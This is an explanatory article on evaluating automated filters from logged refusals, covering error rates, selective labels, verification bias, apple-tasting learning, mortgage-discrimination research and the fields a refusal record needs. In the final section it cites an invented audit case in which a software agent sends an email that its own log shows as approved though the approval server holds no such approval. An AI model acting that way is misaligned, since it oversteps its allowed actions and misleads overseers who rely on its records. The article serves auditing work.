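# Audit Trails for Automated Decisions: Using Logged Refusals to Evaluate Filters

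## Filters, refusals and the records they leave

An automated filter is a rule, a model, or a process combining people and models that accepts or refuses each case it receives. Banks use filters on loan applications, welfare agencies on benefit claims, social media companies on posts, and AI companies on the prompts people send to their models. Developers of software agents (programs that issue commands on their own to complete a task) often place a filter between the agent and the machine it works on. A refusal is a filter's decision to block, reject or decline a case.

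Filters wrongly refuse some cases and wrongly accept others. These mistakes are hard to count because refused cases often leave little evidence. Accepted cases have a later history that someone can examine, but for some refused cases, the event that would have shown whether the refusal was right never happens.

### Four results and four error rates

Here, a case is "bad" if the filter should refuse it and "good" if the filter should accept it. The filter can refuse or accept either kind, so there are four possible results. Their names come from testing, where "positive" means that the test flagged something. A false positive is therefore a good case that the filter refused, and a false negative is a bad case that it accepted.

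Suppose a filter receives 10,000 cases, of which 500 are bad. It refuses 600 and accepts the other 9,400.

| | Filter refuses | Filter accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bad cases** | 450 (true positives) | 50 (false negatives) | 500 |
| **Good cases** | 150 (false positives) | 9,350 (true negatives) | 9,500 |
| **Total** | 600 | 9,400 | 10,000 |

The filter has made 200 mistakes, or 2% of its decisions. This error rate combines errors that hurt different people, so it leaves out most of what people want to know. Four more specific rates each divide one kind of error by a row or column total.

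| Rate | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Share of good cases that the filter refused | 150 / 9,500 | 1.6% |
| False negative rate | Share of bad cases that the filter accepted | 50 / 500 | 10% |
| False discovery rate | Share of refused cases that were good | 150 / 600 | 25% |
| False omission rate | Share of accepted cases that were bad | 50 / 9,400 | 0.5% |

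An honest applicant who has not yet applied cares about the false positive rate, the chance that the filter will refuse a good case. Someone the filter has just refused, or an office staffing an appeals desk, has more use for the false discovery rate, the share of refusals that were mistakes (one in four in the example). The false negative rate matters most to whoever is responsible for preventing the harm the filter targets, because it gives the share of harmful cases that get past. The false omission rate is the share of approved cases that should have been refused, which matters to people who deal with what the filter lets through, such as a lender holding the approved loans or a reader scrolling through the posts that stayed up. Recall is one minus the false negative rate (90% in the example), and precision is one minus the false discovery rate (75%).

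The two errors often hurt different parties. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) gives the example of lending, where a false negative is an unpaid loan, which hurts the lender's bottom line, while a false positive mostly hurts the applicant who would have repaid. The lender therefore has a much stronger commercial reason to track false negatives than false positives.

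The same mistakes can look large or small because the rates have different denominators. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) includes both kinds of rate. Of the hundreds of billions of items that people produced on Facebook and Instagram that quarter, Meta reported removing less than 1% and wrongly removing less than one in 1,000. It also reported precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was wrong. The first error rate is low mainly because Meta removes so little of what people post, and it would stay low even if a much larger share of removals were wrong. By the end of the first half of 2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.

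The false discovery rate also depends on how common bad cases are, which is independent of the filter's skill. If the filter from the example kept the same false positive and false negative rates but received 10,000 cases of which only 50 were bad, it would refuse 45 of the bad cases and about 157 of the good ones. Roughly 78% of its refusals would then be wrong, up from 25%. Precision measured in one setting is therefore weak evidence of how the same filter would perform in another.

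### Judging a case that the filter refused

These calculations all require knowing which cases were good and which were bad. How anyone could know this about a refused case depends on what makes a case bad.

A reviewer can sometimes tell whether a refusal was correct by examining the case again. Deleting a post does not change whether it broke the platform's rules, so a reviewer can still judge it if the platform kept a copy. Meta's *Precision metric* page describes estimating precision this way, from samples of content on which the company had acted. The Department of Labor's *UI Benefit Accuracy Measurement Fact Sheet* describes a similar programme for unemployment claims. US states draw random samples of denied claims every week, and trained investigators reconstruct how the state handled each one, using data that they verify themselves. Denying a claim does not change whether the worker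 quit or was laid off. An engineer can likewise read a blocked command and work out whether it would have deleted a database.

A second review can also be wrong, because the reviewer can err or the standard may be at fault. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) points out that the people who audit a platform's removals usually share a rulebook, a training pipeline and tooling with the system they are checking. If the rulebook is wrong, the audit will repeat the mistake and the published figure will not show it. These auditors count a removal as wrong only if it is inconsistent with the platform's own policy, which is a narrower test than whether users or the public would consider it wrong.

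In other settings, whether a case was bad depends on an event that can happen only if the filter accepts the case. A lender wants to refuse people who would not repay. If it refuses someone, there is no loan, so there is no repayment or default to observe, and a reviewer cannot find out which would have happened by rereading the application. Bail decisions have the same problem, because a judge learns whether a defendant would return for the court date only by releasing the defendant. *The Selective Labels Problem*, the 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues that named this situation, uses bail as its example.

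D'Amour encountered the problem as a graduate student, while advising a company that wanted to know whether machine learning could improve its decisions on very small loans. The data came from human loan officers. When an officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, the company could check the repayment record to see who was right. Loans the officers had refused had no repayment records, so the company had no direct way to test whether the model was right to approve some of them, which was the question that mattered for extending credit to more people.

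Following a framework by Ben-Michael and colleagues, D'Amour writes Y(0) for the outcome if the lender made the loan, with Y(0) = 1 for default and Y(0) = 0 for repayment. Every applicant has a value of Y(0), at least in principle, and the false positive rate is the share of applicants with Y(0) = 0 whom the lender refuses. The lender observes Y(0) only for the people it lent to. The missing values also affect later filters, because lenders build credit scores from past repayment, and these data leave out rejected applicants, as Ehrhardt, Biernacki and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reject inference methods in credit scoring*.

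If the 10,000 cases above are posts, reviewers can reread the 600 that were removed and find roughly the 150 removed by mistake. If they are loan applications, the lender will eventually see 50 defaults among its 9,400 borrowers, but rereading the 600 refused applications will not separate with certainty the 150 people who would have repaid from the 450 who would not.

One filter can raise both kinds of question. An auditor can check whether a bank misread a rejected applicant's income or broke its own lending rules, but nobody can check whether that applicant would have repaid. Similarly, a reviewer can decide whether a prompt to an AI model violated the provider's written policy, but the refusal may have removed the evidence of whether the user would have used the answer to hurt someone. So it helps to define "wrong" for a particular filter before asking how often it is wrong.

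### Decision logs and audit trails

Answering either kind of question requires some trace of the refused case. A decision log records, case by case, what was put to a filter and what the filter decided. Open Policy Agent, a widely used program that other software queries to find out whether an action is permitted, can keep such a log automatically. According to its *Decision Logs* documentation, each entry includes the policy queried and the input supplied, and the program attaches an identifier to each decision it returns.

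An audit trail is a decision log kept so that someone other than its writer can later reconstruct and check the decisions. Many computer logs don't meet this standard. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines an *audit log*, in its broadest sense, as "a chronological record of system activities", while an *audit trail* must be sufficient for someone to reconstruct and examine the sequence of events from beginning to result. The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security standards for card payments, treats the two terms as synonyms, but its definition requires the trail to be independently verifiable.

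*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot has steered a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators need to know which version of the model was running, how the bank had configured it and who approved its release. In many organisations, those facts are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. The paper proposes a single chronological record that reveals tampering and includes both approvals and technical events.

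A log can also be technically complete and still lack the information an auditor needs. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes replaying a decision from evaluating it. Many logs let an engineer reproduce an output from the same model and inputs, which proves that the software is consistent but not that the model had the right data or was fit for the purpose. Similarly, *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that a software agent's tool history may show that the agent sent a message without showing which request authorised the recipient.

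This difference matters legally in US consumer credit, where a lender that refuses an applicant must be able to state the principal reasons. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) said that lenders using AI may not use a standard checklist unless it accurately reflects the factors they relied on. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) concludes that the trail behind a credit decision must give those reasons in a form consumers can read, which isn't required of logs written for debugging.

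### Why refusals often go unrecorded

Refusals are often the worst-documented part of a filter's work, even though they are the decisions that people dispute. A lender keeps an account, a payment schedule and years of statements for an approved loan because it needs them to run its business, but it has no further business use for a refused application. A 2026 draft submitted to the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, describes the same pattern in AI systems that generate content, where "the event vanishes" when the system declines a request, leaving no receipt and no log entry that an outsider can reach.

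Software defaults also affect whether refusals are recorded. Gatekeeper, a tool that applies Open Policy Agent's rules to clusters of servers, logs its denials only if an operator sets a particular option, according to Open Policy Agent's *Handling Constraint Violations* page. This default fits poorly with older ideas of what an audit trail is for. ATIS's *audit trail* entry in a telecommunications glossary begins with a record of "both completed and attempted accesses", which includes refused attempts.

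Public reporting has also left out refusals. In 1975 the US Congress passed the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act to discourage redlining, the practice of treating whole neighbourhoods as ineligible for credit. The original reports covered only the loans that lenders made or bought. They left out the number of applications that lenders denied, as *The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act at Thirty-Five* (Fishbein and Essene, 2010) recounts. Readers could see that a neighbourhood received few mortgages, but not whether lenders had turned people down or few people had applied. Congress widened the law in 1989. American Banker's *Excerpts from Fed Study on Bias in Home Lending* records the first release of the new data, in which lenders reported every home loan application they received, its outcome, and the applicant's race or national origin, gender and income. The requirement to report denied and withdrawn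 applications was still in place when the CFPB (2023) reviewed the rules.

The US Department of Labor has accuracy data on paid unemployment insurance claims going back to January 1988, but it began investigating denied claims only in August 2001. States must now take part in the checks on denials, according to *Workers Denied* (2025), a report from the US workers' rights group NELP.

Logs sometimes leave information out deliberately, and the reasons can be good. *When Agents Act Unwatched* warns that rich logs can expose private records and credentials to developers or auditors who have no need to see them. *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026) describes a server that checked each command a language model proposed. When the server declined a command, it logged the tool involved, a refusal code and the fields that had failed the check. It never logged the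 content the model had supplied, because the developers did not want model-written text in the server's audit records. The paper still defends that choice for a system in live use. During the research, however, it resulted in ten days of measurements that showed a required field was missing but not where the model had put the information instead. Although the developers had logged every refusal, they could not tell what was causing the refusals until they added a temporary record of the omitted content.

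Anyone who wants to measure a filter's errors therefore has to work out how much they can learn without a record of refusals, what a record must contain to be useful, and how to judge the refused cases in it.

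## Why accepted outputs alone cannot show how well a filter works

Suppose a company kept records of the cases its filter accepted but not of those it refused. Its reviewers read all 9,400 accepted cases from the earlier example and find 50 bad ones. These are the false negatives, and dividing them by 9,400 gives a false omission rate of about 0.5%. The company still can't calculate the false negative rate, which is the 50 divided by all the bad cases, including those the filter refused. It can't calculate the false positive rate either, because every false positive is a refused case.

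### Two filters, one set of accepted cases

A hypothetical second filter also receives 10,000 cases and refuses 600. It accepts the same 9,400 cases as the first filter, including the same 50 bad ones, but only 60 of the 600 cases it refuses are bad.

| | First filter | Second filter |
|---|---|---|
| Good cases accepted | 9,350 | 9,350 |
| Bad cases accepted | 50 | 50 |
| Bad cases refused | 450 | 60 |
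| Good cases refused | 150 | 540 |
| **False omission rate** | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| **Recall** | 90% | 55% |
| **False positive rate** | 1.6% | 5.5% |
| **Precision** | 75% | 10% |

Any method that estimated recall from the accepted cases alone would produce the same estimate for both filters, even though their true recalls are 90% and 55%. Having more reviewers reread the 9,400 cases would not help.

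The second filter lets through no more bad cases than the first because only 110 bad cases reached it, compared with 500 for the first. A low false omission rate can mean that a filter catches most bad cases or that there were few to catch. Even a filter with no skill can have a low rate. If only about 3 of the 600 refused cases were bad, the share of bad cases would be about the same among refused and accepted cases, as if the filter had refused cases at random. Recall would then be about 6%, and the reviewers would still find 50 bad cases among the 9,400 accepted.

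Calculating the missing rates from the accepted cases alone would give meaningless results. The false positive rate would always be zero, since those data contain no refusals. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves a version of this for fairness audits. One common standard, equality of opportunity, requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of approval whatever their group. Among accepted people that chance is 100% in every group, so the measured gap is always zero, however differently the lender treats the groups.

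### What each extra record adds

Write R for the number of refused cases and b for the number of those that were bad. Given what the reviewers found among the accepted cases:

- recall = b / (b + 50)
- false positive rate = (R − b) / (R − b + 9,350)

If the company never counted its refusals, it knows neither R nor b. Recall could be anything from zero to just under 100%, and so could the false positive rate. The reviewers found that 50 bad cases got through, which rules out perfect recall but little else.

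The number of refusals alone is easy to record, and it limits the possible values of recall and the false positive rate. With R = 600, b must lie between 0 and 600. If every refusal was right, recall is 600 / 650, or 92%, and the false positive rate is zero. If every refusal was wrong, recall is zero and the false positive rate is 600 / 9,950, or 6.0%.

The upper bound on the false positive rate is low here only because the filter refuses so little. A lender that refused 5,000 of 10,000 applicants, and saw 50 defaults among the 5,000 it accepted, could conclude only that its false positive rate was between 0 and 50%.

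Now suppose the company kept the refused cases. It draws 100 of the 600 at random, reviewers judge them again, and 25 turn out to be good. The best estimate is that 150 of the 600 were good, which gives a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1.6%. A standard 95% interval for the share of good cases runs from about 17% to 35%, and applying the formulas to those two limits gives the ranges in the last row below.

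| What the company has | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on accepted cases | 0 to just under 100% | 0 to just under 100% |
| The same, plus a count of 600 refusals | 0 to 92% | 0 to 6.0% |
| The same, plus 100 random refusals re-judged | 89% to 91% | 1.1% to 2.2% |

A hundred judgements have narrowed the range for recall from 92 percentage points to about two. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for reviewers' mistakes. It also assumes that reviewers can tell a good refused case from a bad one, which they can't do for loan or bail decisions.

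### Selective labels in symbols

Under selective labels, as *The Selective Labels Problem* points out, the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample of all cases. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, write the problem compactly. For each applicant, X is the information on the application, D is 1 if the lender made the loan and 0 if it refused, and Y\*, like Y(0) in the previous section, is 1 if the applicant would default given a loan. The lender's data contain not Y\* but

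Y = D × Y\*

For a borrower, D is 1 and Y equals Y\*. For a refused applicant, Y is 0 whether or not they would have defaulted, so a zero in the data can mean either that a borrower repaid or that an applicant was refused a loan.

Suppose a lender approved 70% of the applicants with a particular income and credit history, and 4% of those borrowers defaulted. The default rate for everyone with that profile is

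0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × (default rate the refused applicants would have had)

The unknown rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the total lies between 2.8% and 32.8%. The width of that range, 30 percentage points, is the share of applicants the lender refused. Data on more borrowers would make the 4% estimate more precise but leave the range about as wide.

Only an assumption can narrow this range. The usual one is that refused and accepted applicants with the same recorded information would default at the same rate, which gives an overall default rate of 4%. This is often hard to believe, because loan officers and judges act on things that the data omit. A judge may respond to a defendant's behaviour in the courtroom, for example. Rambachan and colleagues let the analyst choose a weaker assumption. If refused applicants would have defaulted at between one and three times the borrowers' rate,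 the overall rate lies between 4% and 6.4%. Using data from a large Australian bank, they found that a credit score looked more accurate for higher-income than for lower-income applicants when they ignored hidden differences between accepted and refused people. They then calculated how large those differences would have to be for the accuracy gap to vanish across all applications, so that readers can judge whether differences of that size are plausible.

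The accepted cases cannot show which assumption is right. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, show that when nothing restricts how the selection worked, any set of default probabilities for the refused cases fits the observed data equally well. They also find that an analyst can sometimes show that a better algorithm exists without knowing the missing outcomes. The analyst fills in every missing outcome as if the algorithm under review had been right. If a rival algorithm is still more accurate for both groups under study, and no less fair, it must be better whatever the true outcomes were. The error rates of the algorithm under review remain unknown even then.

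The same gap affects models trained on accepted cases. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) points out that such a model estimates the chance of default among people whom a human would approve, P(Y | X, D = 1), when the developer wants the chance among everyone, P(Y | X). A standard correction gives extra weight to accepted people who resemble the refused ones, but it requires every kind of person to have some chance of acceptance, and some have none. In New Hampshire, for instance, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so there may be no released defendants who resemble them.

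De-Arteaga and colleagues propose treating the human decision as correct wherever experts almost always refuse. They tested this on calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, using partly artificial outcomes in which confident refusals were always right. A model trained only on observed outcomes did badly on the cases that staff confidently screened out, and tests on cases with known outcomes did not reveal this. Their method may suit a developer who trusts the experts, but an auditor can't use it to check whether the refusals were right, because it assumes that they were.

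A medical example suggests how badly performance can differ between the two groups. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models to read electrocardiograms (ECGs) from emergency patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive heart test. Each model's score was the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen patient with the outcome above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. Among tested patients, the models scored 0.740 to 0.770 at predicting who would need a blocked artery opened or bypassed. Among untested patients, they did worse than guessing, scoring 0.381 to 0.478 at predicting a serious cardiac event within 30 days.

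Untested patients have no test result to predict, so their scores are based on a different outcome and are not strictly comparable with those for tested patients. But the paper also describes a mechanism that could reverse the ranking. A patient with a normal-looking ECG gets the invasive test only if something else worries the doctor, such as severe symptoms. Among tested patients, a normal-looking ECG can therefore go together with disease, and a model given only ECGs learns to treat it as a warning sign. In the paper's simulation, reweighting the tested patients fixed this only when the weights used both their ECGs and the information that had guided the doctors, which the model did not have.

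### The older medical version

Medical statisticians studied this problem decades earlier under the name "verification bias". A screening test is cheap, but the definitive test, often a biopsy, is invasive, so doctors mainly biopsy people whose screening result was abnormal. Calculating the screening test's accuracy from biopsied patients alone therefore gives a distorted answer. The missing cases here are mostly people the test cleared, whereas a lender is missing the applicants it rejected.

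The mistake was common. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980. A later review found the bias in 54% of 112 studies.

Begg and Greenes published a correction for verification bias in 1983. In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) illustrate it with an invented group of 500 patients scanned for cancer.

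| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Using only biopsied patients, the scan appears to catch 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity (the medical word for recall) of 91%. But doctors biopsied three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of the others, so most of the cancers that the scan missed are not in the count. The correction assumes that, within each row, patients without a biopsy have cancer as often as those with one:

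corrected sensitivity = (n₁ × p₁) / (n₁ × p₁ + n₂ × p₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of patients with abnormal and normal scans, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares of biopsied patients in each row who had cancer. The estimated number of cancers is 100 × 50/75, or about 67, in the abnormal row and 400 × 5/40, or 50, in the normal row. Corrected sensitivity is 67 / 117, or 57%. Specificity, the share of healthy patients whose scan was normal, rises from 58% to 91%. The scan therefore misses far more cancers and raises far fewer false alarms than the uncorrected figures suggested.

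The same formula applies to the filter from earlier. Pooling the 100 re-judged refusals with the 9,400 accepted cases without weighting would give a recall of 75 / 125, or 60%. Scaling the sample of 100 up to all 600 refusals turns the 75 bad refusals into an estimated 450, which gives the correct recall of 450 / 500, or 90%.

Statisticians call the assumption behind the correction "missing at random". Here it means that, among patients with the same scan result, those who had a biopsy are as likely to have cancer as those who didn't. It would fail if doctors had biopsied those 40 patients with normal scans because they could feel a lump. If only 2.5% of the other 360 had cancer, instead of 12.5%, the normal row would contain 14 cancers instead of 50, and the scan's true sensitivity would be 83%. The data in the table fit both rates. Checking a random sample makes the assumption true by design,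 which is why the 100 refusals had to be drawn at random.

Even when the assumption holds, the corrected figure can be very unstable. Cronin and Vickers calculate that if the biopsies of patients with normal scans had found one cancer instead of two, the corrected sensitivity would be 87% instead of 77%, so one patient in 500 changes the result by ten percentage points. They also re-examined a cervical cancer study of 435 women that had reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, and found that one missed case would have cut it to 70%.

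Estimates of a filter's recall show the same instability when a company checks only a sample of accepted cases. If reviewers read 1,000 of the 9,400 accepted cases and found five bad ones, the 95% interval for the total number of false negatives would run from about 15 to 109. Even if the company knew that exactly 450 refusals were right, recall could range from about 80% to 97% across that interval.

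The correction also needs at least a few checked cases among both the accepted and the refused. If a lender never sees an outcome for anyone it refused, the second row is empty and the formula cannot be calculated.

### Filters that learn only from what they accept

Many filters learn from the results of their own decisions. If a filter wrongly refuses certain cases, it gets no outcomes from them that could correct the mistake, so it can keep refusing similar cases.

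Suppose a lender makes money on any group of borrowers in which fewer than 5% default. It starts lending to newly self-employed people, whose true default rate is 4%, and reviews the results after 20 loans. The chance that at least two of the 20 have defaulted, an apparent rate of 10% or more, is about one in five. If the lender then stops lending to the group, it will see no more outcomes that could change its mind, and it may refuse good applicants forever. A lender that makes the opposite mistake, and lends too freely to a risky group, soon sees the defaults and corrects it.

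Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992) modeled this mathematically in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*. A learner receives apples one at a time and decides whether to taste or discard each one. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, give spam filtering as an example, because people rarely check the messages the filter has hidden.

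The difficulty of a problem can depend on which decisions produce feedback. If a learner knows that exactly one variety of apple is rotten, it can taste every apple until it finds that variety, and it makes one mistake. If it knows instead that exactly one variety is good, it has to keep tasting apples that are probably rotten to find the good one, because it learns nothing from the apples it discards.

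A learner can escape by sometimes accepting a case that its current rule would refuse. Helmbold and colleagues worked out how much this costs. Take a learning method that, if it always saw the right answer, would accept at most *a* bad cases and refuse at most *r* good ones. They showed how to convert it into a method that learns only from accepted cases and makes, on average, at most

*a* + 2√(*T* × *r*)

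mistakes over *T* cases. The square root comes from a trade-off. If the learner accepts a random fraction *p* of the cases it would otherwise refuse, it takes on up to *pT* extra bad cases. Each error in its rule lasts for about 1/*p* wrongly refused cases before a random acceptance exposes it, which adds about *r*/*p* wrong refusals. The total is smallest when *p* is √(*r*/*T*).

With *T* = 10,000, *a* = 10 and *r* = 4, the learner should accept 2% of the cases it would otherwise refuse and can expect at most 410 mistakes, compared with 14 if it saw every answer. Over a million cases the limit is 4,010 mistakes, so the maximum expected error rate falls from 4.1% to 0.4% of decisions. Raman and colleagues prove that for some problems no method can keep mistakes from growing with the square root of the number of cases.

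*Deterministic Apple Tasting* gives a way to choose exploratory acceptances without randomness. It works for every class of rules that randomised methods can learn, provided that one rule in the class is always right. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies learners that may choose which case to judge next but still learn nothing from a case they refuse. A lender that wants to find out whether its refusals are correct therefore has to approve some people it expects to default, or get the missing outcomes from somewhere else, such as a more lenient lender.

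### Mortgage lending in the 1990s

In the 1990s, American economists argued over whether mortgage lenders discriminated against minority applicants. One group used records of denied applications and another used defaults on approved loans, and their results seemed to contradict each other.

The data that lenders began to disclose after a 1989 change in the law showed that lenders denied Black and Hispanic applicants far more often than white ones. The data did not include credit histories, so lenders could reply that the applicants differed in ways the figures left out. *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (Munnell, Tootell and colleagues, 1996) describes how the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston sought the missing information by asking lenders in the area for 38 further details about applications made in 1990, including credit history, debts, employment and the size of the loan relative to the property's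 value. The request covered Black and Hispanic applicants and a random sample of white ones.

Lenders had denied about 28% of the Black and Hispanic applicants and 10% of the white ones. After the researchers adjusted for the new information, the gap fell from 18 percentage points to about 8. Lenders thus appeared to treat applicants with similar records differently depending on their race or ethnicity. The study did not show which of the denied applicants would have repaid.

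Berkovec, Canner and colleagues used defaults to test for discrimination in mortgage lending, first in *Race, Redlining, and Residential Mortgage Loan Performance* (1994). They studied loans from the late 1980s insured by the Federal Housing Administration, a government agency that covers lenders' losses when borrowers default. They reasoned that if lenders demand more of Black applicants, those approved should default less than white borrowers with similar recorded characteristics. They found that Black borrowers defaulted more. In a 1998 paper, they also compared local markets, reasoning that lenders with few competitors can discriminate more easily, and again found no sign of discrimination in the loans' performance.

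The reasoning goes back to the economist Gary Becker, but his test applies to borrowers at the margin, the ones a lender only just accepts. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* states the equivalent test for judges. If judges are unbiased, Black and white defendants who only just qualify for release should commit misconduct at the same rate after release. This need not hold for averages over everyone accepted. Suppose a lender can see each applicant's true risk of default, and 1,000 people apply from each of two groups.

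| Risk of default | Group A applicants | Group B applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 700, all accepted | 200, all accepted |
| 5% | 100, all accepted | 600, all accepted |
| 8% | 200, all accepted | 200, all refused |
| **Average default rate among borrowers** | **2.8%** | **4.0%** |

This lender discriminates against group B by refusing people with an 8% risk while accepting people with the same risk from group A. Yet its group B borrowers default more on average, because more of them are in the 5% band. If it stopped discriminating and accepted everyone in the table, the group B rate would rise to 4.8%. Group B defaults more in both situations, so a higher average default rate cannot show that the lender treated the groups equally. Becker's comparison at the margin detects the bias, because the riskiest accepted people have an 8% risk in group A and a 5% risk in group B.

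Berkovec and colleagues compared borrowers with similar recorded characteristics instead of relying on raw averages, but this helps less than it seems to. In the table, accepted borrowers in the 5% band default at the same rate whichever group they belong to, so an analyst who could compare people of equal risk would see no difference and miss the discrimination. The test can detect discrimination only through factors that the lender saw and the researchers did not, such as savings or help from relatives. If the groups differ on average in those factors, the test has the same problem as a comparison of raw averages.

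The two findings are therefore compatible, because the lender in the table would produce both. It would deny group B applicants more often than other equally risky applicants, and it would also see more defaults among its group B borrowers. The Boston design tested more directly how lenders treated applicants, but its answer depended on the quality of the records and on whether they included everything lenders had legitimately considered, and critics challenged the records on both points.

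Day and Liebowitz (1998) argued in *Mortgage Lending to Minorities: Where's the Bias?* that data errors and missing variables accounted for much of the apparent effect of race. The Boston researchers replied that they had checked the records and that the gap remained when they left out doubtful ones. A more difficult dispute concerned a variable recording whether the applicant had met the lender's own credit guidelines. Adding it to the analysis shrinks the effect of race considerably, and critics said that it captured details of credit history that the other variables missed. Defenders responded that it was the lender's own judgement, possibly recorded after the decision, so adjusting for it could hide the bias under study.

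Ross and Yinger (2002) reanalysed the data in *The Color of Credit* and concluded that the main criticisms did not account for the gap. They left open the possibility that the gap arose because lenders had different underwriting standards and minority applicants more often applied to stricter lenders.

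## What a refusal record has to contain

The argument over the Boston data was partly about the field where the lender noted whether an applicant had met its credit guidelines, because the lender might have filled it in after deciding. A log that records every refusal can have the same weakness. One way to choose the log's fields is to ask, for each one, which calculation would be impossible or wrong without it. The examples below use the filter from the earlier sections, which refused 600 of 10,000 cases and was wrong about 150 of them.

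### The input, the score and the version

A refusal record must contain the input as the filter received it and a link to what the person submitted, because the two may differ. Suppose an applicant earns $4,200 a month, but the lender's software misreads the payslip as $2,400 and refuses the loan. If the lender keeps only the payslip, a reviewer will find the refusal wrong but will not see that a misreading caused it. If the lender keeps only the extracted figure, the reviewer will see a low income and agree with the refusal.

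Many filters calculate a score and refuse cases above a threshold. The record should contain both numbers so that the company can work out what a different threshold would have done. Suppose 200 of the 600 refusals scored between 0.8 and 0.9, and 110 of those were good, while the other 400 scored higher and only 40 were good. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 would have cut false positives from 150 to 40 and raised precision from 75% to 90%. It would also have let through another 90 bad cases, lowering recall from 90% to 72%.

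The record also needs the version of the model and the version of the written policy, because both change. If an old model made 300 of the refusals and got 100 wrong, and its replacement made the other 300 and got 50 wrong, the pooled false discovery rate is 25%, but the old model's rate is 33% and the new model's is 17%. A reviewer who applies today's policy to last year's refusals will count some as mistakes only because the rules have changed.

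In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) lists what an operator must specify before anyone can check a claim about a software agent: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. If a required field is missing, the result may be "undecidable", however many other events the operator logged.

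### Counting refusals correctly

Some filters block a case when something breaks, such as a database lookup that times out. Unless a field marks these blocks as errors, they look like refusals. Suppose 60 of the 600 refusals were timeouts. Timeouts are unrelated to whether a case is bad, and 95% of all cases are good, so about 57 of the 60 blocked cases would be good. The 540 real refusals would then include about 93 wrong ones, or 17%, and the company could prevent the other 57 by repairing the lookup. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026), the internet draft mentioned earlier, gives system errors their own type of entry.

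People and programs often try again after a refusal. If an agent repeated one harmless command until the filter had refused it 100 times, those attempts would make up 100 of the 150 false positives. Counting them as one mistake gives 51 wrong refusals out of 501, or 10% instead of 25%. An analyst may want either figure, so the record needs an identifier that links repeated attempts. It also lets the analyst see whether someone later got through with a corrected form.

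Records also need identifiers that match them to records in other systems. Zhao gives an invented example of a firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log lacks this identifier and the server that issues approvals has lost its log for the relevant hour, so nobody can establish whether a person approved the email.

If a person can override the filter, the record should include the model's recommendation, the final decision and who made it. Suppose the model recommended 650 refusals and staff released 50 of those cases, all of them good, leaving the 600. Precision would be 75% for the whole process but only 69% for the model alone. Kamimura's draft has an optional yes-or-no field for human involvement, which would not show whether the person changed anything.

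It also matters which system recorded the approval. For another of Zhao's invented emails, the agent's log contains a confirmation under a user's name, but the approval server's complete log contains no matching approval. The email therefore broke the firm's policy, even though it looked approved in the agent's log.

Two more fields record probabilities: the chance that the company would pick this refusal for re-judging, and the chance that it would let the case through as an experiment. Suppose a company re-judges all 100 refusals close to the threshold and a random tenth of the other 500. It finds 60 good cases in the first group and 9 among the 50 it draws from the second. Pooling them gives 69 / 150, or 46%. If each reviewed case instead counts as one divided by its probability of selection, the estimate is

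(60 / 1 + 9 / 0.1) / 600 = 150 / 600 = 25%

which is the true rate. An analyst who did not know the probabilities would have no way to make this correction.

Appeals and outcomes may arrive months or years later. The company should add them to the record without overwriting the original decision. If a successful appeal replaces "refused" with "accepted", the log no longer shows the false positive.

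### An example record

This invented record of a refused loan contains all of these fields.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record and time | r-48213, written on 14 September 2026 at 10:02:15, one second after the decision |
| Case and attempt | Application 7719, second attempt; the first, r-48209, ended in a system error |
| Result | Refused (the other possible values are "accepted" and "error") |
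| Input as the filter received it | Loan of $6,000; monthly income $2,400; monthly debt payments $1,150; one missed payment in two years |
| Original documents | Links to encrypted copies of the application form and payslip |
| Score and threshold | Estimated chance of default 8.1%; refuse at 5% or more |
| Versions | Credit model 4.2; lending policy 11 |
| Rules that fired | Debt payments above 45% of income (48%); score at or above threshold |
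| Rules that did not fire | Identity unconfirmed; more than two missed payments |
| Reason given | Debt payments too high for income |
| Person involved | Model recommended refusal; loan officer 12 reviewed the case and agreed |
| Sampling | 10% chance of re-judging, not selected; 2% chance of being let through, not selected |
| Deletion date for documents | 14 October 2028 |
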